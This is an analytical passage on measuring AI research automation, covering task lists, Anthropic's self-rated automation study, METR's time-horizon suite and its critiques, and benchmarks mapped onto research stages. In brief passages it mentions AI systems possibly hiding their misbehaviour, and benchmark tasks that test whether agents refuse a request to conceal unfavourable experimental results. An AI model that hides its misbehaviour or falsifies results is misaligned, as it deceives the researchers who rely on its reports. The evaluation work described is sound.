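Two other descriptions of AI research appeared in early 2026. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote one as a basis for proposing company metrics. The other is in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

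| List | Divisions | Adds | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Six areas, with eight tasks in four of them | Researchers' accounts of their own work | Company functions such as fundraising |
| Epoch AI | Six stages, more than sixty tasks | Detailed tasks in hardware operations and in serving models | The time and cost of each task |
| Chan and colleagues | Four stages, from ideas to analysis | Safety and security research | Stages for communication and for studying other work |
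| Toner and colleagues | Scientist tasks and engineer tasks | Hardware design and manufacture, in its definition | Research that doesn't improve capabilities |

Including safety research in a task list matters because agents may speed it up less than other work. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research could be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. An overall automation figure would hide any such difference unless evaluators also reported safety research and other AI research separately.

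Toner and colleagues note that their breakdown covers only core research functions. An AI company also has to raise money, hire people, buy or rent computing hardware, and manage its offices. Most of these functions have little to do with experiments, but a company needs chips to run the experiments its agents propose. O\*NET's entry does include budgets, staffing and negotiations with vendors.

The lists also use the same words for different work. Owen puts writing and debugging code under "designing experiments", as do Chan and colleagues, whereas Epoch AI has separate stages for Design and Build. Toner and colleagues assign coding to engineers, but when they map the six interview categories onto the two roles, they class all of "designing experiments" as scientists' work. They also list interpreting unexpected results as a scientist's task but class "analysing results" as engineers' work.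 A good score on a coding test could therefore count as evidence about experimental design or about engineering, depending on the list.

The lists broadly agree that research runs from ideas through experiments to analysis, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the lists are not independent. Chan and colleagues say they roughly follow Owen, and Toner and colleagues use the six categories from the interviews. Kwon is an author of both the GovAI paper and Epoch AI's list. Owen expanded a description of research from the paper that introduced MLAgentBench, an early benchmark for machine-learning agents. Evaluators who use a task list to find what benchmarks miss should be wary of one whose outline comes from a benchmark.

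### Who should rate the tasks?

Epoch AI's ratings are the authors' own judgments, and the post reports no check of whether other raters would agree. The authors call their approach "quite subjective" and suggest that others develop better ones, such as internal benchmarks. They also ask AI researchers to correct the list.

In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine core contributors to an open AI model each rated 11 categories of task in their own work on a five-level scale. The team then agreed on a level for each category. Two operational categories, experimentation and monitoring and deployment engineering, reached level 4. Designing model architectures and designing learning algorithms were at level 2, and no contributor rated either above 3. The other seven categories were at level 3.

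This is roughly what Owen's participants predicted, with monitoring ahead of work that requires new ideas. But the ratings come from colleagues on a single project, who may share habits and blind spots. They also don't correspond to levels on Epoch AI's scale. The ZGCM-1 team's level 5 requires AI to identify research objectives and coordinate improvement across stages, while on Epoch AI's scale an agent that monitored training runs without help would reach level 5 for that task even if it never chose an objective. Only one of the 99 ratings was a 5, which may partly reflect the ZGCM-1 team's stricter definition.

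Anthropic has used Epoch AI's scale in a much larger study of its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measures of AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and separate Claude evaluators assigned the automation levels.

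By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level (level 3) or higher, and none was fully autonomous. About two-thirds was therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions and combine the parts.

Anthropic's tree is built from records of actual work, and its smallest categories outnumber the tasks on Epoch AI's list by about six to one. However, those records may omit important decisions made in conversation, while routine coding leaves plenty of written records. Claude was also the rater, and it may misjudge its own contribution. A second copy of Claude may repeat the mistake. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks, without seeing Claude's answers, would show how serious this problem is.

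Epoch AI's list does not weight tasks by time or cost, and better raters would not change that. Epoch AI says that even a perfect list would not be enough to forecast automation, and that someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each task. It presents the list as a signal to use alongside benchmarks and time horizons. It also suggests surveying researchers about how much AI speeds up each task, which would help show AI's effects but not how much each task matters.

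Earlier waves of automation also give reason for caution. Owen's review of them found that ratings of how automatable tasks were, and attempts to match tasks to patents, explained perhaps 1–10% of later changes in hiring and wages. Epoch AI's scale describes what AI does now, which is easier than predicting, but forecasters who extrapolate from its ratings would have to predict too.

### Automated research may not resemble human research

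Every list described here is based on how people do research today. Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress by very different routes, in which case a list of human tasks would "completely miss the action". It gives writing summary memos as an example of a task that could disappear.

The objection seems strongest for Communicate and weakest for Run. People write memos and hold meetings partly because each of them knows only part of a project, so agents with access to the same complete records might need to do far less of this. But chips will fail and training runs will become unstable whether people or agents are in charge.

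It is harder to predict how much Decide will matter as agents improve. Researchers choose their experiments carefully partly because their own time is scarce. If agents made coding almost free, a company could test dozens of ideas instead of debating which was best, and good judgment would matter less. Yet each experiment also uses computing power, and three of Owen's participants thought a shortage of it could hold back automation. Companies may be able to test every idea in small experiments, but they can't do so in their largest training runs, so a person or an agent will still have to choose.

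Automation also creates work, and Chan and colleagues expect that people may spend more time checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. None of the lists has a separate stage for checking agents' work, although Pistillo and colleagues treat this checking as one of the three main parts of AI research that companies are handing over to AI.

Epoch AI proposes adding missing tasks and updating the ratings as AI improves. Changing the list makes it harder to compare one year with the next, because adding tasks that people still do can lower the share that is automated. Evaluators could avoid this by keeping the 2026 list fixed and maintaining a current one beside it. They could use the fixed list to measure how much of the old work AI had taken over, and the current one to track how much of the new work still depended on people.

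## METR's time-horizon suite

The task suite that forecasters use most belongs to METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It provides many test results, whereas the ratings in task lists for AI research record people's judgments of what AI can do. The suite includes only tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used it to introduce the time horizon, and many forecasts of automated AI research now rely on METR's chart of time horizons against release dates.

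### What the suite contains

The original version combined 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1–30 seconds | Picking out which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute–30 hours | Writing a script that converts data between formats, with only example files as a guide |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Making a model-training script run faster |

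METR wrote the single-step Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) tasks so that its chart could include models from before 2023, which could do almost nothing longer. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies nearly all the tasks between one minute and several hours long. Within that range, models from 2024 and early 2025 went from mostly succeeding to mostly failing as tasks got longer.

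RE-Bench is the closest of the three to AI research, but it makes up only 4% of the tasks. It has seven environments, each with a score that the agent tries to improve.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning script | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| GPU kernel | Write a fast low-level program for a graphics chip | Running time |
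| Scrambled embeddings | Repair a language model whose internal word representations are in the wrong order | Prediction error |
| Scaling laws | Use small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run | Quality of the prediction |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without some standard operations, such as division | Prediction error |
| GPT-2 chatbot | Train a small 2019 model to answer questions | Win rate, judged by another model |
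| Rust contest problems | Build prompts and tools that help an older model solve programming problems | Share of problems solved |

The scaling-law environment is the closest to a real research decision, because the agent must choose which small experiments to run before it commits to an answer. Even there, someone else has chosen the question and defined a good answer. A team at a frontier company also inherits code from people who have left, competes with other projects for chips, and gets results that fit none of its hypotheses. After a month, it may have to admit that its idea was a poor one, a judgment that none of the seven environments requires an agent to make.

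### From human times to a time horizon

METR timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these professionals' attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. The researchers had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

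RE-Bench tasks have no natural end, so they needed a different rule. Every environment has a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked on that environment for seven to nine hours.

Each agent attempts each task about eight times. The researchers then fit an S-shaped logistic curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

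Here t is the time a task takes a human, β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes. With natural logarithms, β is then about 0.86, and the curve gives these predictions:

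| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2% |

An agent with a horizon of 110 minutes can fail more than a third of one-hour tasks and pass about a fifth of eight-hour ones. The horizon does not measure how long the agent runs, which may be a few minutes.

The horizons rose with model release date, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3. They doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

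### Which research tasks can get in

A task belongs in this kind of suite only if a program can score the result, a newcomer can do the work without inside knowledge, and METR can afford to pay people to do it while being timed. Each condition excludes a familiar part of AI research.

A benchmark that relies on automatic scoring can include debugging tasks if the evaluator already knows what the repaired program should output, but it can't include choosing between two research directions, because no program can compute which was better and the researchers may not know for a year. It also can't include most writing or explanations of odd results.

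The second condition, that tasks be self-contained, affects the human times as well as the choice of tasks. Research inside a company depends on knowing things like which experiments have failed and why a setting has an unusual value. To measure the effect of such knowledge, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a small set of issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon thus corresponded to work that would take a competent person new to the code two hours, and a maintainer might have finished the same work in 7 to 24 minutes.

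Cost limits the length of the tasks. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's essay for the AI news site Transformer, reports that HCAST's participants earned $50–$100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, three successful timings of one 167-hour task would cost about $25,000–$50,000 if nobody failed, and twice that if half of the attempts failed after just as many hours. METR also avoided tasks in which one mistake ruins everything, partly to reduce the cost of timing. Supervising a large training run is such a task, and timing people on it would also require chips that cost far more than their wages.

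### Does success in the suite carry over to real work?

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the suite's tidiness matters. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the situation is novel and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, the models, all released by early 2025, did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model scored above 30% on the messier half and thinks this should have been the headline result.

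However, success rates rose at similar speeds in the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau in either. This supports extrapolating the trend to slightly messier work. It is weaker evidence for extrapolating to research, because a program can score even the messier tasks, and none of them involve other people or agents. OpenAI's o1 also gave up too early in 16 of the 32 failures that the researchers examined, a weakness that would matter a great deal in research.

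METR's next test changed how success was judged rather than the tasks. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' automatic tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff read 15 of its solutions in full and found none that a project could accept without changes.

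Only four of those 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong despite passing. The reviewers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. That is a third of the original 1.3 hours, so the agent's work could still have saved time, but the estimate leaves out the time needed to review that work.

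This was a pilot study, with few solutions and with reviewers who didn't maintain the projects. In March, METR (2026) published a larger study that used SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench software issues. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The solutions came from five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

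Reviewers are inconsistent, so the researchers mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. The researchers then divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests, and acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

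The study is much less informative about the trend. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The benchmark had also become less reliable by then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material had entered models' training data.

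METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a first review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

These results may not transfer directly to AI research, because mature open-source projects require documentation and tidy code that throwaway experiments don't need. But one researcher whom Owen interviewed most wanted help with code that runs smoothly but produces mathematically wrong results, a fault that can pass both an automatic test and a quick human review. The size of the gap in research is therefore unknown, though missing documentation probably accounts for less of it than in open-source projects.

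### Longer tasks, fewer human times

Models soon outgrew the original suite. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the total to 228 tasks and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had timed only five of those 31, so the lengths of most of these long tasks were estimates. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with the new suite and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

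By February, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated even with the extra tasks, meaning that the best models passed almost everything in it. Saturation is a particular problem for this method because if a model passes most of the longest tasks, its curve falls to 50% at or beyond the edge of the data, and technical choices about the curve start to determine the estimated horizon. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a single modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

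The update of November 20, 2026 added harder tasks, which are estimated to take people much longer. On these tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. Twenty-seven hours is closer to three and a half working days than to the "work week" described in some news reports. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes.

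The answer also depends on which humans the estimates describe. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on earlier tasks. If that ratio held for the new tasks, work that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours. Nobody has shown that it does, but the comparison is relevant because agents at an AI company would replace insiders like these maintainers.

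### The new judgment tasks

The November update also makes an exception to the rule that a program must be able to score every result. One new task was real AI research work. Models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs.

METR's employees considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the best grade, "borderline above the bar", and that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That grade seems at odds with the employees' judgment, but perhaps a design can narrowly pass a grading threshold and still not be one that a busy researcher would choose to run.

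In another task, models scored the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, in its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Another of that evaluation's five tasks was a budget version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR relied heavily on the training contest when it judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it called a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). For its broader view of automation at Anthropic, METR refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on far more internal information.

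The judgment results can't be plotted on the time-horizon chart because a horizon requires many tasks of different lengths and a clear line between success and failure. METR has only a few judgment tasks, graded by opinion. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year looks like rapid progress, but it doesn't give a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart those two grades are or how much more a model must improve before METR would use its designs.

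### A wrong level or a wrong trend

Witkin argues that METR's chart is beyond repair. Some of his objections concern the people whose completion times METR used as the human baseline. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and there were only about three successful attempts per task. METR's review of recordings found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

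He also objects that participants earned more by working slowly, but the bonuses make this less clear than he suggests. The fastest person to finish a task received a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the group's average time. If the rate is $80, the average is four hours and three people compete, the bonus is $320, and an equal chance of winning it is worth about $107. Working another hour earns $80 but lowers that chance. A participant who expected to lose anyway therefore had reason to go slowly, but one with a fair chance of winning did not.

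METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but its original paper had already addressed much of this. Kwa and colleagues say there that they trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. They add that even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still point to agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade. The arithmetic supports them, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts the date at which a model reaches any given horizon by only about a year.

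This defence assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks. Witkin disputes this because he suspects that experts would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose, for example, that the horizon on METR's chart rises from 1 hour to 16 hours.

| How the times compare | Earlier model | Later model | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in contractors' time | 1 hour | 16 hours | 4 |
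| Insiders' time, if contractors always take 8 times as long | 7.5 minutes | 2 hours | 4 |
| Insiders' time, if contractors take twice as long on the 1-hour task and 8 times as long on the 16-hour task | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 2 |

The constant error changes the level but not the trend. The growing error halves the number of doublings, so a doubling time of 3.6 months on the chart would be 7.2 months when measured in insiders' time.

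*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this dispute by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Including that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals around models' horizons by only 14%, although Witkin had predicted enormous confidence intervals for the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

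That is good evidence for the trend, though ErnestScribbler acknowledges one weakness. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and checking this would take data that METR hasn't released. If it did, the times recorded for the long tasks are shorter than an average participant would need, and the true trend is faster than the chart shows. This bias would run in the opposite direction to the one Witkin proposes.

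The trend may also be affected by what the models were trained on. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Newer models may have seen more of this material. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that progress in 2025 depended on just 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours. Most tasks of about that length involve cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies deliberately train for. A METR employee, commenting on the post in a personal capacity, replied that curves other than the logistic also produce an exponential trend, which answers a statistical concern but not the concern about targeted training.

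Equal multiples of the time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a modest improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, took much more. Part of the steady rise in the chart reflects where the easier stretches of the scale fall.

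Data from AI companies suggest that time horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal describes calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and required 80% success instead of 50%. Naam's horizons for real work were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June. If so, METR's trend is wrong as well as its level, unless employees have started giving the models harder work, as people tend to do when a tool keeps improving.

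## AI research benchmarks placed on the task list

METR's time-horizon suite consists mostly of software and machine-learning engineering tasks. In other suites, agents replicate papers, interpret results or review manuscripts, so together they might cover the parts of AI research that METR's leaves out. One way to check is to match each suite to the six stages of Epoch AI's task list: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

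### Ten suites

Two new suites are designed to test more than engineering. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AARRI-Bench, which has 82 tasks that a research intern might get, such as checking a colleague's table against the experiment logs. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks built from recorded sessions of researchers using agents on their own projects.

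Five older public suites (MLE-bench, MLGym, PaperBench, CORE-Bench and SUPER) date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe their internal suites in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The two suites listed below appear in the 2025 cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The tenth benchmark is a test METR ran on a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun.

| Suite | The agent receives | It must produce | Basis of the score |
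|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Data from a past contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site | Predictions for unseen data | The contest's own metric |
| MLGym | A research problem with baseline code | A method that beats the baseline | The problem's metric |
| PaperBench | A machine-learning paper | New code that replicates it | A rubric for code, execution and results |
| CORE-Bench | A published paper's code and data | Answers about the results | Match with the correct answers |
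| SUPER | A research code repository and an experiment to run | The experiment's results | Match with an expert's results |
| AARRI-Bench | Papers, logs, code or messages | A repair, report or decision | Automatic checks, all of which must pass |
| ARE-bench | A researcher's request and unfinished project | The next step of the project | A checklist applied by an AI judge |
| NanoGPT test | Training code and up to $10,000 | Faster training code | Speed-up for the money spent |
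| Anthropic's internal suite | Code for training models or running AI chips | Faster code or better models | Thresholds in hours of expert work |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Code and records from a past problem at OpenAI | An explanation of the cause | Right or wrong |

The launch scores for the five older suites are too old to show what current agents can do. PaperBench has a recent result, but only for Code-Dev, a reduced version that grades the code without checking that it runs or reproduces the paper's results. Lin and colleagues cite a Code-Dev score of 93.0% for the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max. Wang, Lv and colleagues list PaperBench as having 8,316 tasks, but these are separately graded requirements from only 20 papers. A mapping that counted each requirement as an item would give each paper the weight of more than 400 tasks on average.

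On AARRI-Bench, the best of 16 combinations of model and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) passed 56 of the 82 tasks, or 68.3%. It used Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer among the strongest models. This combination passed 10 of the 13 tasks that call for independent judgment, such as refusing to falsify a result, and 8 of the 14 that call for hands-on technical work. Both groups are small, but there is no sign in these results that judgment tasks are harder.

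However, the instructions for some of those tasks reveal much of what the agent would otherwise have to work out. In one task, a senior researcher tells the agent to report the only significant result out of 12 experiments and hide the rest. The published instructions already state the corrected significance threshold and note that the result misses it.

Agents did much worse when they had to notice a problem themselves. In one task they reviewed a manuscript with fabricated data, in which the last digits of all the results were identical. Only one combination of model and harness caught this, and the same model missed it in a different harness.

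In ARE-bench, a more recent benchmark, an agent passes a task only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has 15.6 items on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, and the other five models passed fewer than 40%. Even the weakest model satisfied about 80% of individual items.

Each ARE-bench task starts in the middle of a project, among outdated files and failed attempts. Three models passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues counted only the requested output and general professional standards. The rate fell to between 28% and 40% when they added requirements from earlier decisions and project files. Part of this fall is automatic, because adding checks to an all-or-nothing score can lower it but never raise it. The change in the models' relative scores is more informative, because the gap between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3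 grew from 0.4 percentage points, nearly a tie, to 11.6.

All-or-nothing scores are also sensitive to judging errors. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of items at random, a flawless answer graded on 16 items would fail 28% of the time. Two alternative AI judges disagreed on about 7% of items. The researchers say independent human ratings are the next step.

The company suites are harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI-Proof Q&A contains 20 problems, each of which delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, so it is unusually close to frontier work. Anthropic's suite uses thresholds such as the result an expert would reach in eight hours. According to METR (2026), the more recent system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also report results against thresholds based on human time. Meeting such a threshold shows that an agent can match a fixed amount of human work on a problem,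 but not whether it would still match a human if both had more time and money.

### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR proposed a measure that does compare agents and people at different budgets. The expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent makes more progress, and with a larger one the person does. If A(x) is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves with x dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the x at which

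A(x) = x ÷ c

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Participants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours of work and together produced a 9.8% improvement. That is roughly 14 hours for each 1%. After adding an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, c is about $2,500.

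Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a horizon of $3,300, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3%. Its final improvement was about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best models but called their changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

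The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. At $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR's estimate of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out most background work. One contributor spent about 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas, in addition to direct work on 18 records. That adds 28 hours per record to the direct work, which the two contributors reported as 24 hours on average. Including this time would roughly double the human cost and lengthen the horizons.

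The results also come from older models. *The Decoder's METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and companies have released stronger models since. The starting point may also have been unusually hard for agents. METR (2026) had counted four recent records by AI agents by April, so they may already have found some of the improvements that suit them best.

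### The placement rule and two worked items

The placement below is original, not Epoch AI's. A stage counts only if the agent must do that stage's work and the score directly assesses it. "Indirect" means the work affects the score only through a later result, so the stage does not count. In MLE-bench, for example, an agent may design experiments to compare models, but the benchmark scores only the final predictions, so Design is indirect. Build includes preparing data and software environments as well as writing code. A written answer counts as Communicate only if it has to inform or persuade another person, rather than just record a solution.

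An AARRI-Bench task about a faulty download is easy to place on the task list. The agent receives a download script, a training program and a page of instructions that gives the correct dataset's checksum, a code computed from a file's contents. If the downloaded dataset's checksum matches, the agent should start training. If it doesn't, the agent must leave the training program alone and write a file explaining the mismatch.

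The script supplies an outdated dataset, so the agent should stop. The task is data preparation, which belongs to Build. It doesn't count as Run, even though the instructions mention training, because an agent that passes never trains anything. It doesn't count as Communicate either, because the agent's explanation only records the fault.

A repair task from ARE-bench is harder to place because it covers four stages. In the task, a researcher is reimplementing CylindFormer, a method for matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene, from its paper. Training has started, but one of the error measures is stuck at zero and each step takes about 28 seconds. The agent receives the unfinished code, the paper, a training log, the dataset and one chip. Within four hours, it must get training working without departing from the paper's method, then hand over the project.

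| Stage | What the checklist requires |
|---|---|
| Decide | Nothing, because the researcher has set the goal |
| Design | Nothing, because the paper sets the method |
| Build | Training data, model and error measures that follow the paper |
| Run | Training that resumes and produces usable saved models |
| Analyze | Validation results with evidence |
| Communicate | A guide to the files and an account of repairs and progress |

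Agents got the training running again in two recorded attempts. One attempt passed all 20 checks, and the other passed 16, with all four failures in Build. For instance, the second attempt used a single ratio in place of two separate tests of how far an image region and a group of 3D points overlap. Its experiment no longer tested the method in the paper. A suite that checked only whether training had resumed would have given both attempts full marks.

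### What the table shows

Applying the rule to all ten suites gives the following table. The placement of AARRI-Bench relies on its published examples.

| Suite | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyze | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | – | Indirect | Yes | Indirect | Indirect | – |
| MLGym | – | Indirect | Yes | Indirect | Indirect | – |
| PaperBench | – | – | Yes | Yes | Indirect | – |
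| CORE-Bench | – | – | Indirect | Yes | Indirect | – |
| SUPER | – | – | Indirect | Yes | Indirect | – |
| AARRI-Bench | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| ARE-bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NanoGPT test | Indirect | Indirect | Yes | Yes | Indirect | – |
| Anthropic's internal suite | – | Indirect | Yes | Indirect | Indirect | – |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | – | – | Yes | Yes | Indirect | – |
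| **Suites that count** | **2** | **1** | **8** | **6** | **2** | **2** |

The Build stage has the most benchmarks. Analyze has fewer than it first appears to, because most suites score the result and not the agent's interpretation of it. CORE-Bench, for example, requires an agent to find the right number but not to say whether that number supports the paper's conclusion.

The benchmarks cover "Run" surprisingly well, but mostly because several suites require agents to start a program and collect its output. The NanoGPT test goes a little further because METR charged the cost of experiments to each agent's budget. Experiments made up 70–90% of spending in most attempts, so wasteful ones directly worsened the result.

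AARRI-Bench and ARE-bench together add only 157 tasks, but they raise coverage from 33% (Build and Run only) to 100%. Design counts as covered only because of ARE-bench.

Results from ARE-bench suggest that the thinly tested stages are harder. The benchmark uses its own seven stages, and an agent passes a task at a stage only if it satisfies every item there. The seven models had an average pass rate of 71% for Code, compared with 59% for Design and 57% for Execution, which includes running, monitoring and repairing experiments. Design and Execution were among the three hardest stages for every model. Suites that concentrate on coding therefore probably make agents look more capable of research than they are.

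### Tasks with almost no tests

A stage can be marked "Yes" even if important parts of it go untested. Epoch AI's list divides the Run stage into three parts, and the ten suites directly test only one of them, monitoring runs, mostly on a small scale. In ARE-bench, for example, only eight of the 75 tasks use GPUs, and none uses more than four.

| Task | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
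| Deciding whether to scale a method | AARRI-Bench: whether to continue tuning a small model | High cost and conflicting evidence |
| Allocating computing power | NanoGPT test: spending a fixed budget | Competing projects |
| Watching large training runs | OpenAI-Proof Q&A: explaining past problems | Spotting a problem in time and acting on it |
| Coordinating projects | AARRI-Bench: ranking six students' requests | Following up over weeks or months |
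| Recovering clusters | None | The whole task |
| Keeping models available to users | None | The whole task |

One existing test does cover decisions about whether to continue a line of work, but it is very simple. The agent reads logs from five attempts to improve a text classifier by changing two settings. The results have stopped improving, and the agent is supposed to recommend trying something else. By contrast, a research lead at a frontier company may have to decide after one small experiment gives promising results and another gives disappointing ones, and a wrong decision could tie up a large cluster.

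The coordination task has a similar limit. Six PhD students send requests to their adviser, and the agent must rank the requests by technical importance instead of emotional tone. A student whose test data has leaked into the results should come before one who is worried about the wording of an introduction. This is part of managing research, but the agent never finds out whether its advice worked and never has to change its plan when a student gets a new result. Agents finished nearly all AARRI-Bench tasks in under ten minutes.

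The two untested tasks are operational, so the ten suites provide no direct evidence about whether an agent could keep clusters and public services running.

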